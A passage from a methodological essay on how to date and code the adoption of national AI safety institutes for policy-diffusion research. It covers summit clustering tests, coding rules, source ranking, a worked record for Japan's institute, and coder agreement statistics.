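| Earlier adopters seen by the others at risk, June to November | 7 | 6 |
| South Korea hosts a summit in its adoption month | yes | no |

*Own calculation. Earlier adopters are those that adopted before the month began.*

With the later adoption date, Singapore and the European Union become possible influences on South Korea. South Korea is no longer a possible influence on the seven other jurisdictions at risk between June and November, which changes 42 rows of data for governments whose own adoption dates stay the same. South Korea also remains in the risk set for six more months. Its domestic traits take their October values instead of their April values, and the variable for hosting a summit no longer coincides with its adoption.

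Annual data would hide some of the differences between the rules. Both of South Korea's dates fall in 2024, so a yearly measure of its economy would be the same under either rule. The United States announced its institute in November 2023 and named a director in February 2024, so every yearly measure would come from a different year even though the dates are only three months apart.

Switching all the dates from announcement to operation changes the order of adoption only slightly, but it changes the gaps between adoptions much more. Of the 36 pairs among the nine jurisdictions with usable dates under both rules, three change order. Canada falls behind Singapore and the European Union, and South Korea falls behind the European Union. South Korea and Singapore also change places if South Korea announced its institute before 22 May. Britain leads the United States by six days on announcement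 dates and by 97 days on operational dates. The longer gap makes it look as though the United States had time to watch the British institute, although the US government had already decided to have one.

### The apparent effect of earlier adopters

A simple way to look for influence is to compare the monthly adoption rate when few others had adopted with the rate when many had. The next table does this for 13 jurisdictions from October 2023 to December 2025. It leaves out India, which has no operational date, and stops before the uncertain start of Australia's institute.

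| Rule | Adoptions with 0 to 4 earlier adopters | Adoptions with 5 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | 7 in 87 jurisdiction-months (8.0%) | 2 in 102 (2.0%) |
| Operational | 5 in 101 (5.0%) | 3 in 108 (2.8%) |

*Own calculation. France's operational date is entered as February 2025.*

The rate falls by three quarters under the announcement rule and by less than half under the operational rule, probably because the keenest governments went first. The governments left in the risk set had less interest in AI safety or fewer specialists. This explanation is more likely than earlier adoptions putting other governments off. Domestic traits in the model should account for some of the difference between early adopters and the remaining governments, but only if the researcher has measured the right ones.

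The operational rule makes the fall smaller because it counts Canada and South Korea as adopting later, when five other institutes were already running. Both governments had decided to create an institute half a year earlier, so part of the apparent influence of those five comes from the time it took to open one.

### What each mechanism predicts

The coding rule makes some mechanisms easier to find than others, even when researchers try to separate learning, emulation, competition and coercion by choosing weights that fit each one.

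| Mechanism | Predicted pattern | Countries that get a high weight | Rule that most favours finding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | Adoption follows evidence that an institute elsewhere works | Those whose institutes have shown results | Operational |
| Emulation | Adoption follows that of respected peers, whatever the results | Peers and allies | Announcement |
| Competition | Governments respond quickly to rivals and ignore others | Rivals in AI or in setting standards | Announcement, with exact days |
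| Coercion | Dependent governments adopt after a demand | Those able to impose a cost | Legal creation |

*Own compilation.*

Governments can learn from an institute only after it has produced results. CFG wrote in September 2024 that the institutes' public work still consisted of British evaluations, draft codes of practice and general international coordination. Seven jurisdictions had announced institutes by then, so under the announcement rule most of them had little evidence to learn from. Operational dates are later and leave more time for learning, but a government may only have learned how to run an institute it had already decided to found.

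A stronger test would use the results themselves. In *Who Learns from What in Policy Diffusion Processes?*, Gilardi (2010) studied cuts to unemployment benefits in rich countries and separated a reform's policy effects from its electoral effects. Right-wing governments tended to respond more to information about electoral consequences. A comparable measure for the institutes might be how many dangerous capabilities an institute found or how many developers gave it access.

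Governments can emulate each other without waiting for results, so emulation can happen quickly. Announcements suit emulation because they are public and other governments are part of the audience. Araujo and colleagues describe the first two summits as key events for news about the institutes, and write that the process leading up to Bletchley heavily influenced all three first-wave bodies. An announcement near a summit therefore looks like emulation, even if the government had other reasons for acting.

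Statistical models can also indicate emulation where there is none. Some test whether one government in a pair moves towards the other's policy. Boehmke's *Policy Emulation or Policy Convergence?* used simulations to show that later adopters appear to copy the leaders even when they act independently, because the leaders already have the policy. Boehmke proposed limiting the comparison to cases in which a government had an opportunity to copy.

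If competition drives adoption, countries should respond to particular rivals. CFG thought that countries' desire to shape international AI governance had created "positive competitive dynamics", with institutes appearing in several countries. The United States announced its institute the day before Britain launched its own, which fits a race for influence but also fits two governments preparing for the same summit. Monthly data would not show which event came first, and using the dates when the institutes began operating would make the American response look slow.

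The legal-creation rule favours inferring coercion because a government under outside pressure may have to show that it has complied, and a statute or decree is the clearest proof. Counting the EU AI Office as an adoption by all 27 member states would make coercion look even more likely, because every member would adopt on the same day after a decision in Brussels. The actual cases show little sign of coercion. The Seoul statement set no penalty for failing to create an institute, and Germany took two years after signing to approve one.

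A single membership date makes ten decisions look like one coordinated act. Functional dates depend on when agencies first had the staff to test models, which makes domestic capacity look more important than foreign examples. Operational dates have a milder form of the same bias. In a statistical model, civil-service pay or the supply of AI specialists will probably predict openings better than they predict announcements, because they affect how long an announced institute takes to recruit.

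### Inconsistent measures of the mechanisms

Even with perfect dates, a model can identify a mechanism only if its variables measure that mechanism. *Problems (and solutions) in the measurement of policy diffusion mechanisms* (Maggetti and Gilardi 2016) examines how researchers measured mechanisms in 114 articles published between 1990 and 2012. Because an article could study several mechanisms, the dataset has 152 observations. In 31 of these, the article did not explicitly define a mechanism. The table shows the indicators used in the other 121.

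| Mechanism | Policy's success elsewhere | Earlier adopters | Shared membership of an organisation | Geographic closeness | Similar position in a network | Trade | All indicators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | 18 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 6 | 2 | **47** |
| Emulation | 3 | 7 | 14 | 11 | 12 | 4 | **51** |
| Competition | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 13 | 5 | **23** |
| **All mechanisms** | **21** | **12** | **22** | **24** | **31** | **11** | **121** |

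*Figures from Maggetti and Gilardi.*

Learning means responding to a policy's consequences, but only 18 of the 47 measures of learning used the policy's success as an indicator. Researchers used five of the six indicators to measure all three mechanisms. Two researchers could therefore run the same model on the same data, get the same coefficient and attribute it to different mechanisms.

Maggetti and Gilardi left coercion out because they define diffusion as a process that no central actor coordinates. Other scholars include coercion, so scholars also disagree about how many mechanisms there are.

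They then looked for underlying patterns with qualitative comparative analysis, a method that searches for combinations of conditions leading to the same outcome. The outcome was the mechanism an article studied, and the conditions were the article's indicators and research design. The six combinations found for learning together covered only 41% of its cases, the six for emulation 33%, and the four for competition 19%. Emulation also required a looser standard of consistency than the other two. Measures of learning and competition had become somewhat more uniform after 2008, but measures of emulation had not.

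In the lottery study, for example, Berry and Berry expected neighbouring states to matter for two reasons. A state could learn about a lottery's effects from its neighbours, and it might compete with them because residents could cross the border to buy tickets. Berry and Berry's count of neighbours cannot separate learning from competition. Lutter's *The adoption of lotteries in the United States, 1964 - 2007* found evidence of both regional competition and growing social acceptance.

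The two easiest indicators to collect for AI safety institutes are the number of previous adopters and membership in the international network. Maggetti and Gilardi regard both as ambiguous. Joint membership may reflect either shared norms or a flow of information, and a count of adopters does not measure norms directly. Maggetti and Gilardi advise researchers to measure one mechanism well instead of several badly.

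### Adoption dates near the summits

Testing whether adoption dates cluster around summits requires no weights. If governments time their institutes to the summits, more adoption dates should fall near a summit than expected by chance. The four summits opened at Bletchley on 1 November 2023, in Seoul on 21 May 2024, in Paris on 10 February 2025 and in New Delhi on 16 February 2026.

The test counts a date as near a summit if it falls within 30 days of the opening, before or after. Each summit then has a window of 61 days, and the four windows together cover 244 days. The period from 1 October 2023 to 30 November 2026 has 1,157 days, so a date chosen at random has a 21.1% chance of falling in a window. If the dates are independent, the probability that at least *k* of *n* fall in a window is

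*P* = Σ C(*n*,*m*) · 0.211^*m* · 0.789^(*n*−*m*), summed from *m* = *k* to *n*,

where C(*n*,*m*) is the number of ways to choose *m* dates from *n*.

| | Announcement rule | Operational rule |
|---|---|---|
| Near Bletchley | United Kingdom, United States | United Kingdom |
| Near Seoul | South Korea, Singapore, European Union | Singapore, European Union |
| Near Paris | India, France | France |
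| Near New Delhi | none | none |
| **Share near a summit** | **7 of 12 (58%)** | **4 of 9 (44%)** |
| Expected by chance | 2.5 of 12 (21%) | 1.9 of 9 (21%) |
| Probability of at least this many by chance | 0.5% | 10% |

*Own calculation. The operational column leaves out Australia, whose starting date is unknown.*

Announcements cluster around the summits more than chance would easily explain, but the evidence that openings do is weaker. If Australia's institute began work near the New Delhi summit, the share of institutes that opened near a summit would rise to 5 of 10, and the probability of a share that high arising by chance would fall to 4%. If it began at another time, the share would be 4 of 10 and the probability 14%.

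Of the nine jurisdictions with dates for both the announcement and the start of work, six announced near a summit and four began work near one. The difference between the rules comes from the United States and South Korea, which announced near a summit but opened later. Canada announced 44 days before the Seoul summit, just outside the window.

A narrower window does not weaken the result for announcements. At least six of the 12 announcements came within 14 days of a summit, compared with 1.2 expected by chance. The hosts are a more serious concern, because Britain, South Korea and France each announced an institute near a summit they were hosting, and a host has unusual reasons to have something ready. Without these three, 4 of the remaining 9 announcements fall near a summit, and the probability of this clustering arising by chance rises to 10%.

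Results for the other rules show how crude the test is. Under the membership rule, all ten dates are the same day, that of the San Francisco meeting, but none falls in a window because that meeting was not one of the four summits. Under the legal-creation rule, one of the three dates falls in a window, because South Korea's AI Basic Act came into force 25 days before the New Delhi summit. That can hardly be a response to the summit, since the government had promulgated the act a year earlier.

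### Emulation or a common deadline

Even a strong cluster of adoptions would not show that governments copied each other, because they may have responded separately to the same pressure. Maggetti and Gilardi compare this to people opening umbrellas when it starts to rain. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 was one such pressure, and according to Carnegie Endowment (2024), it spurred policymakers to address emerging AI risks.

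A summit also gives governments a common deadline for announcing institutes. Suppose that five governments decide independently, in different months, to create institutes, and that each saves the news for the next summit because ministers will be on stage with journalists present. Their announcements fall in the same week although none influenced another. Emulation would produce the same adoption dates, but the summit would then affect whether a government creates an institute, not just when it announces one.

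According to CFG, the Paris summit also gave all the institutes a common deadline for technical work, because governments and companies had agreed in Seoul to develop thresholds for severe AI risks and were due to confirm them in Paris. A government without an institute had a practical reason to create one before the summit.

India shows that an announcement date can be misleading on this point. Its minister announced the institute 11 days before the Paris summit, but the ministry had been consulting on the idea in October 2024. The Carnegie Endowment had already interpreted India's participation in the Seoul ministerial statement as a sign of political interest in an institute. The Paris summit may have determined when India announced the institute, but India was interested in the idea before then.

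A deadline should also produce gaps with no announcements, because governments delay announcements they would otherwise have made earlier. The eight months without an announcement between Seoul and January 2025 fit that prediction, but they also fit a simpler explanation, that the interested governments had already acted and the rest needed more time. Knowing when governments made their decisions internally would help to choose between the two explanations.

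### Uncertain dates

Errors in adoption dates can change a study's conclusions. *The Problem of Data Quality in Analyses of Opioid Regulation* (Horwitz, Davis and colleagues, 2018) compared sources that date American prescription drug monitoring programmes. Some estimates differed by a factor of two, and some changed sign, depending on which source supplied the dates.

Errors that fall equally before and after the true date mostly add noise, but errors in one direction are more harmful. For example, if the coder dates every institute from its first published output, countries that publish slowly will look like followers. In a test for emulation, the most harmful errors move dates towards summits. Counting signatures at Seoul as announcements raises the share of countries dated near a summit from 7 of 12 to 10 of 13, and lowers the probability of a chance result from about 1 in 190 to about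 1 in 38,000. This apparent gain in certainty comes from dating countries by a document that leaders signed at the summit.

Germany's operational date is interval-censored, because the evidence places it only between June and early August 2026. The model can use the whole range. If the monthly hazard is 10%, the probability that Germany adopts in one of those three months, given that it had not adopted before June, is 1 − 0.9³, or 27.1%. If a coder enters August instead, the model uses the probability of two months without adoption followed by adoption in the third, which is 0.9² × 0.1, or 8.1%.

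This solves only half the problem, because Germany's date also affects whether the model counts it as an influence on other countries. Whether Germany counts as an earlier adopter for Italy in July 2026 depends on a day that nobody has published. A practical solution is to draw a date at random from each country's range, fit the model, and repeat several hundred times. If *ρ* is positive in some runs and negative in others, the dates are too uncertain to support a claim about influence. Functional dates need the widest ranges, because most are only latest possible dates.

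### A model with about a dozen events

Even with more precise dates, there would be very few adoptions. The announcement rule gives 12, the operational rule 10 and the legal-creation rule 3. Splitting the data into months adds hundreds of rows, but most of them record no adoption.

A rough calculation shows how little 12 events can reveal. Suppose that a trait divides the jurisdictions into two groups with equal time at risk, and *a* adoptions occur in one group and *b* in the other. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of their adoption rates runs from the estimate divided by *F* to the estimate multiplied by *F*, where

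*F* = e^(1.96 · √(1/*a* + 1/*b*)).

With six adoptions in each group, the estimated ratio is 1 and *F* is about 3.1, so the data are compatible with a trait that triples the adoption rate, cuts it by two thirds or has no effect. With the 27 adoptions in the lottery data, *F* would fall to about 2.1. If the three adoptions under the legal-creation rule were split two and one, *F* would be about 11. A full model's estimates would be less precise than these figures suggest, because it has to estimate the effects of time, domestic traits and earlier adopters from the same few events.

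Early results may also describe only the early adopters. *When Is the Right Time to Do a Policy Diffusion Study?* (Mallinson and Jansa 2025) re-estimated models for 83 policies that at least 42 American states eventually adopted, adding adoptions as they occurred. A few more adoptions can drastically change the estimates and their statistical significance. For example, medical marijuana laws first seemed to spread between ideologically similar states, but that pattern disappeared when Mallinson and a co-author extended the data. Mallinson and Jansa say they have reviewed early studies with only 8 to 12 adoptions, about the number now available for AI safety institutes.

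Cure models allow for the possibility that some governments will never adopt. This would suit AI safety institutes, since a country with no advanced AI industry may never want one. But estimating the share of governments that will never adopt takes still more information, and a dozen adoptions over three years provide little.

No event-history study of AI safety institutes appears to have been published by December 2026. Researchers have studied the spread of AI policies across American states, and *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (2026) examines whether the contents of national AI strategies have become more alike. Araujo and colleagues explicitly leave aside why the institutes emerged. Claims that one country's institute caused another's rest on official statements and the order of events.

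### Evidence from documents and interviews

Comparing the institutes' designs can provide evidence that dates alone cannot. If governments copied each other, institutes founded close together should have similar functions. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* made this kind of comparison for the information that governments record about their AI systems. On a scale from 0 to 1, registers adopted within two years of each other had an average similarity of 0.540, compared with 0.504 for those further apart. To test whether this difference could be due to chance, the study repeatedly shuffled the adoption years among the registers and recalculated it. About 18% of the shuffles produced a difference at least as large, so there was no good evidence of copying. The same test would work for institutes, although the coding rule would again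 determine which pairs count as close in time.

Direct evidence of a relationship between governments would be more informative. The study of registers lists borrowed templates, technical assistance, professional networks and policymakers' own design decisions as examples. Some evidence of this kind already exists for Germany, whose institute, according to Pralle and colleagues, draws inspiration from bodies such as the British one. This is better evidence of British influence than the 32 months between the two announcements, but it doesn't show whether German officials were impressed by the British institute's results or its reputation.

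Internal documents could provide more evidence of the mechanism. A memo that discusses the British institute's test results before recommending a German institute would be evidence of learning. A briefing that notes only that other G7 countries have institutes would be evidence of emulation, and a warning about losing influence over testing standards would be evidence of competition. A partner's demand, with a penalty for refusing, would be evidence of coercion. A dated draft could also show whether a government had decided to create its institute before the summit where it announced the decision.

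Starke (2013), in *Qualitative Methods for the Study of Policy Diffusion*, argues that qualitative research can help establish that diffusion happened and distinguish its mechanisms. Interviewers could ask officials which foreign institutes they visited, what alternatives they rejected, and whether they would have gone ahead if no other country had an institute. Berry and Berry point out that surveys of officials can identify real influence between neighbours if the answers are accurate, but that the people responsible for early adoptions may have left or remember them poorly. The oldest AI safety institutes are three years old, so researchers still have a good chance of finding the people who designed them.

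Officials also have reasons to slant their answers. Learning from evidence sounds more responsible than copying an ally, and British officials gain credit if others say they followed Britain. Interviewers should check accounts against documents written before the decision and speak to people on both sides of a claimed influence.

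## Writing and testing a codebook

Researchers will find more dates for each institute in interviews and internal papers, and they need a consistent way to record them. They normally write a codebook, which sets out what to enter for each case and what evidence each entry needs. Researchers who study regulatory agencies, human rights institutions and privacy laws have already faced most of the same problems.

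### How other datasets count and date

In *The global diffusion of regulatory agencies*, Jordana, Levi-Faur and Fernández i Marín recorded the establishment of autonomous agencies in 48 countries and 15 sectors from 1966 to 2007. They treated each of the 720 pairs of country and sector as a separate unit, so a country with an electricity regulator could still adopt one for telecommunications. Their data include only autonomous agencies, which leaves out ministries that regulate an industry directly. Requiring autonomy would also exclude the British AI institute, which is a directorate of a ministry, so a codebook for institutes should record whether an institute is autonomous but not require it to be.

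The scope of this dataset changed before publication. An earlier working paper, *The Global Diffusion of Regulatory Agencies* (2009), covers 16 sectors and starts in the 1920s. A related project, IBEI's *The Spread of Regulatory Institutions*, proposed to include every country with more than a million inhabitants. A population threshold is a good way to define a risk set because it doesn't depend on which governments adopted.

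National human rights institutions are a closer match for AI safety institutes, since they are state bodies that take many forms and have an international association. OHCHR's *SDG indicator metadata* (2024), the UN human rights office's guide to measuring them, defines them as independent state bodies with a constitutional or legislative mandate to protect and promote human rights. A committee of the association decides which institutions meet an agreed standard, the Paris Principles. Applicants submit their founding law, details of staff and budget, a recent annual report and a statement of how they comply. The committee considers practice as well as law and reviews accredited institutions every five years.

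The UN codes full compliance (A status) as 2, partial compliance (B status) as 1, and neither as 0. A 0 can therefore mean that a country has no institution, or that its institution never applied or failed the review. The data also record when an institution was accredited, which may be years after it opened. At the end of 2018, 76 UN members had an A-status institution and 32 had a B-status one, according to the Danish Institute for Human Rights, so counting both gives a total 42% higher than counting A status alone.

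The network of AI safety institutes has no comparable review, and even if it introduced one, the membership date would be the date of the review.

In both fields, researchers later moved from counting institutions to describing them. Welch, DeMeritt and Conrad (2021), in *Conceptualizing and Measuring Institutional Variation in National Human Rights Institutions (NHRIs)*, noted that earlier work had recorded only whether an institution existed. They used sources such as annual reports to code how the institutions are organised, which rights they protect, what they are allowed to do and how they appoint members. Jordana, Fernández‐i‐Marín and Bianculli (2018), in *Agency proliferation and the globalization of the regulatory state*, did something similar for regulatory agencies.

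The best model for a record with several dates is the list of data privacy laws that the law professor Graham Greenleaf has kept for more than a decade. *Sheherezade and the 101 Data Privacy Laws* (Greenleaf 2013) defines what counts as such a law, based largely on OECD guidelines and a Council of Europe convention. Greenleaf's *Global Tables of Data Privacy Laws and Bills* (2015) treats separate legal jurisdictions as countries, so Hong Kong, Jersey and Dubai's international financial centre have their own rows.

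The main date in those tables is the year a country first enacted a privacy law for either the public or the private sector, even if a newer law has since replaced it. Other columns list the latest significant amendment, the supervisory authority and the associations it belongs to. Greenleaf marks laws that are not yet in force and lists bills in a separate table.

Seychelles shows why a single date would not be enough. It enacted a privacy law in 2003 and appears in the table from that year, but in January 2015 the law was still not in force and the country had no data commissioner.

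*172 Countries with Data Privacy Laws* (Greenleaf, 2025) counts countries that had enacted such a law by March 2025. *Data protection and privacy laws now in effect in 144 countries* (Apacible-Bernardo and Bushey), from about the same time, counts 28 fewer. Part of the gap is probably due to laws that governments have passed but not brought into force. The second count also covers only comprehensive laws and may treat small jurisdictions differently.

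Greenleaf (2025) concluded in *Global data privacy laws 2025* that revisions of existing privacy laws had by then become more important than new laws in countries without one. AI safety institutes reached a similar stage much sooner. The British and American governments renamed theirs within two years of founding them, and a dataset that stops at the founding date would not record these changes.

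Stanford HAI uses a simpler rule for national AI strategies. Its 2026 report, which relies on data from the consultancy Oxford Insights, records each country under the year its government published a formal strategy. It lists strategies still in development separately. Stanford HAI cautions that the data show whether a government published a strategy, not whether it implemented one, and so are evidence of intent.

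The same report counts AI safety institutes partly by whether they are operational. Both choices are reasonable, because a strategy is a document and an institute is an organisation. But using the two counts to compare how fast strategies and institutes spread would mean comparing governments' intentions with their capacity.

### One record for each body

A codebook for AI safety institutes should record the dates of events and use a formula to derive the adoption date from them, so that researchers can change the coding rule without doing new research. The coder enters dates such as when a government announced an institute, when a director took charge, and when the first test appeared. An announcement rule then uses the date of the first specific commitment, for example, while a strict operational rule uses the date of the director's arrival or the first technical output, whichever is later.

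Each body has its own record, because a country may have more than one candidate. France would have one record for the 2024 evaluation centre and another for INESIA. A new name doesn't create a new record if the staff and work carry over, so the British taskforce and both later versions of the institute share one record.

| Field | What the coder enters |
|---|---|
| Jurisdiction and level | Country or European Union; whether the creating authority is national or supranational |
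| Names | Every official name, with the dates of use |
| Organisational form | New unit, old centre with a new title, federation or hub |
| Parent agency | The host organisation and its founding date |
| Regulatory power | None, held by the host, or held by the body itself |
| Functions | Each of the nine functions on the CSIS list: clear, unclear or not found |
| Minimum requirements | When the body first met each of the three |
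| Foreign examples | Institutes abroad that the founding documents name |
| Events | One row for each dated event |
| Status | Active, renamed, mandate changed, moved, inactive or closed, with the date of each change |

*Own proposal.*

Every event row has an earliest possible date, a latest possible date, a precision code (day, month, year or "by"), a source, the source's rank and any conflicting date. If the coder knows the exact day, the earliest and latest dates are the same. If the source gives only "December 2023", the coder enters 1 December and 31 December, because a guess at the middle of the month would look like a known date.

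The coder should also explain each blank cell by recording whether the event has not happened, the event happened on an unknown date, a search found nothing, or nobody has searched yet.

### Order of preference among sources

When sources disagree, the codebook should give an order of preference:

1. The text that carried out the event, such as a decree, a budget or a ministry's notice from that day.
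2. The institute's own later documents.
3. News reports from the time that name an official source.
4. Documents from other governments or from the network.
5. Databases, think-tank tables and other compilations.

When documents of the same rank give different dates, the coder uses the date from the document closest in time to the event. The coder records the rejected date in the conflict field so that a second coder can check the decision.

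Japan's launch shows why such an order is needed. CFG's table gives 4 February 2024, but METI's launch notice is dated 14 February. Japan AI Safety Institute's *AI Safety Institute (AISI)* (2024), a set of slides from that June, matches METI's date. CFG's column heading refers to leaders' appointments, so its date could in principle be the day the director took the job. But 4 February was a Sunday, and a simpler explanation is that the "1" in "14" was left out.

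The choice of source for a date can change the order of adoption. Under the operational rule, the US date is 7 February 2024. Japan's date is a week later according to METI but three days earlier according to CFG.

METI's notice and the institute's slides deserve priority because the Japanese government launched the institute and published the notice on the same day. The two sources are not fully independent, since both come from that government. Choosing the date that most sources give would be unsafe because lists can copy each other's mistakes.

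The ranking of sources needs an exception for evidence that an institute is operating. Governments know what they decided, but they have reasons to exaggerate how active a new body is, and they may be careless about other countries. The British AI Security Institute described all ten network members as having institutes when Kenya had none. A dated test or publication should therefore outrank any statement as evidence of when an institute began operating.

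A good source for one event may also omit another. METI's notice mentions no earlier commitment, but the 2024 slides record that Fumio Kishida, then prime minister, announced the institute in December 2023. Japan AI Safety Institute (2025), a later set of slides, repeats this. The launch therefore came between 45 and 75 days after the announcement, whereas a coder using only the notice would date both to the same day. Including the December announcement raises the number of announced institutes at the end of 2023 from two to three.

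### A completed record: Japan

The entries below also draw on the Japan AI Safety Institute's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2024* (2025) and, for membership, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024).

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Jurisdiction and level | Japan; national |
| Names | AI Safety Institute (AISI), February 2024; short name J-AISI by February 2025 |
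| Organisational form | New unit, with features of a federation |
| Parent agency | Information-technology Promotion Agency; founding date not yet searched |
| Regulatory power | None found |
| Functions: clear | Publishing guidelines; sharing them with the public; promoting them internationally |
| Functions: unclear | Technical research; evaluation tools; testing; consortia; domestic innovation |
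| Functions: not found | Investigating breaches of regulation |
| Minimum requirements | State body: 14 February 2024; remit and testing: to be confirmed |
| Foreign examples | The American and British institutes |
| Status | Active; no change of mandate found |

| Event | Earliest date | Latest date | Precision | Source (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime minister announces the institute | 1 Dec 2023 | 31 Dec 2023 | month | Japan AI Safety Institute, slides (2) |
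| Founding statute or order | search found nothing | | | |
| Launch | 14 Feb 2024 | 14 Feb 2024 | day | METI (1); CFG gives 4 February (5) |
| Director in post | unknown | 14 Feb 2024 | by | METI (1) |
| Comparison of Japanese and American AI guidance | 1 Apr 2024 | 30 Apr 2024 | month | Japan AI Safety Institute, status report (2) |
| Guides to evaluation and red-teaming | 1 Sep 2024 | 30 Sep 2024 | month | Japan AI Safety Institute, status report (2) |
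| Test of an advanced model by the institute | search found nothing | | | |
| Network membership | 21 Nov 2024 | 21 Nov 2024 | day | International Network of AI Safety Institutes (1) |

*Own coding. The guide to evaluation has a more exact date, 18 September 2024, elsewhere on the institute's site.*

Several entries, including Japan's, required a judgement. In April 2024 Japan's institute published a comparison of terms in the country's AI guidelines for business and NIST's risk-management framework. If the comparison counts as a technical output, a strict operational rule dates Japan's adoption to April. If not, the date is probably September. There is reason for caution about counting it, because the Japanese side began the work in January 2024, before the institute existed. The April and September outputs have separate rows because a date range should show only doubt about when something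 happened, and the doubt here is about whether the comparison counts.

Testing is harder to settle. In November 2024 Japan took part in a red-teaming challenge in Singapore, where Japan's National Institute of Informatics, two universities and an industry association evaluated language models. METI had listed the informatics institute as a partner agency at the launch, but a partner's test counts only if the safety institute commissioned it, and the status report does not show that it did. The coder should check the network's later joint tests before deciding.

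The entry for regulatory power also needs a note. The institute supports the government with research and standards and by its own account has no enforcement role. But its executive director is deputy chair of an expert panel that the government set up in August 2024 to study AI legislation, and a yes-or-no field would not capture that influence.

### Agreement between coders

A codebook is reliable if two people who use it separately reach the same answers. They should work from the original documents without seeing each other's entries or starting from a published list. At least one of them needs to be able to read the language in which the government published its decision.

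For yes-or-no questions, the usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which allows for the agreement that two coders would reach by chance. If *P* is the share of cases on which they agree and *C* is the share expected by chance, then

*κ* = (*P* − *C*) / (1 − *C*).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose two coders decide whether each of 20 bodies is an AI safety institute.

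| | Coder B: yes | Coder B: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Coder A: yes** | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| **Coder A: no** | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| **Total** | 11 | 9 | 20 |

*Invented data.*

Coders A and B agree on 17 of the 20 bodies, so their observed agreement, *P*, is 0.85. Coder A says yes to 60% of the bodies and coder B to 55%. By chance, both would say yes to 0.60 × 0.55 of the bodies and both would say no to 0.40 × 0.45, so the agreement expected by chance, *C*, is 0.33 + 0.18, or 0.51. Kappa is (*P* − *C*)/(1 − *C*), which is 0.34/0.49, or 0.69.

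That kappa counts as substantial agreement on conventional scales, but 20 cases give an imprecise estimate, with an approximate 95% confidence interval of 0.37 to 1. Because there are so few institutes in the world, a researcher should publish the full table of agreements and disagreements along with the kappa.

A useful test also includes plausible bodies that may not qualify, such as Britain's Safeguarded AI programme, Kenya's Cabinet committee on AI and the Chinese association. Suppose the two coders both counted 17 bodies as institutes, both rejected one, and split on the other two in opposite directions. They would agree 90% of the time, but kappa would fall to 0.44 because coders who each say yes to 90% of cases would agree on 82% by chance.

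Kappa is less suitable for dates, because it treats a one-day error the same as a two-year error. It is better to report how many pairs of dates match exactly, how many differ by a week or less, and the median difference.

The coders should then find out why they disagreed. If one of them entered 4 February for Japan's launch, that coder broke the rule on sources and the codebook can stay as it is. If they disagree about whether the April comparison is a technical output, the codebook needs a clearer definition. They should test the revised codebook on bodies they have not yet discussed, and report agreement from both before and after the revision.

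Agreement between coders doesn't prove that a rule measures the right thing. They agreed on the membership rule, for example, but it produced ten identical dates. Outside experts can catch errors that both coders share. In *Global table of countries with DP laws and bills*, Greenleaf (2021) credits named specialists for information on particular regions but accepts responsibility for any errors. The institutes could also check their own records, but they should have to supply a document to support any change, since an earlier date may make them look better.

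### Results under several rules

A researcher who has recorded the events can run the same analysis under several rules. Five dating rules, three treatments of the European Union, two dates for Singapore and the choice to keep or remove the renamed institutes produce up to 60 versions of the dataset.

A fair objection is that this lets a researcher look for the version with the most striking result. If there were no real effect and the 60 tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. The versions share most of their dates, so the actual chance is lower but still well above 5%.

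Most of the 60 are not defensible for any one research question. A rule should measure what the theory is about, work in every country on public evidence, and not define adoption by the factor meant to explain it. For a study of why governments decide to have an institute, that leaves the announcement rule as the main one and the operational rule as a check, each applied once with the EU excluded and once with it counted as a single adopter. The researcher should report all four results in the same table, including any that contradict the main finding. A study of technical capacity would need a different set, probably with the operational and functional-equivalence rules as the main ones.

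The usual reply to the objection is preregistration, which means fixing the rules in advance in a dated public plan. This works well for experiments, where nobody has seen the data, but less well here because the adoption dates are already public. Researchers can see that announcements cluster around the summits before they choose a rule that dates adoption by announcement.

A plan written now can still bind the researcher on adoptions that have not happened yet, such as a Kenyan or Italian institute, and on tests that new institutes have yet to publish. Findings from the existing dates are better treated as exploratory and checked against later adoptions. Governments set up only a few institutes a year, so that check will take a long time.

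The objection is still a poor reason to use a single rule, because readers cannot tell whether the researcher tried others before publishing. Publishing the event records lets readers apply any rule themselves. Agreement among the four results should not count as four separate confirmations, though, because all four depend on the same few countries.

The plan should also cover later changes to the codebook. The regulatory-agency data covered one fewer sector and several fewer decades in the published article than in the working paper, possibly for good reasons. Each release of the AI safety institute data should have a version number, a closing date and a list of changes. If a new version changes a rule, the researcher should also apply the old rule to the new data, to separate the effect of the rule change from that of new adoptions.
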